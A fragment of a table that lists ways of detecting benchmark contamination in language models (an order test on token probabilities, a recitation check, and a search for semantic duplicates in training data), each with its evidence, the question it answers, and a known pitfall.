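| Order test | Token probabilities and the published order | Did the model see the items in their published order? | A published order that was never random |
| Recitation | Generated text | Can the model reproduce details it could not have worked out? | Hints in the prompt, and the same text in other sources |
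| Search for semantic duplicates | The training data | Does the data contain the same problems in other words? | Errors in judging which texts count as duplicates |
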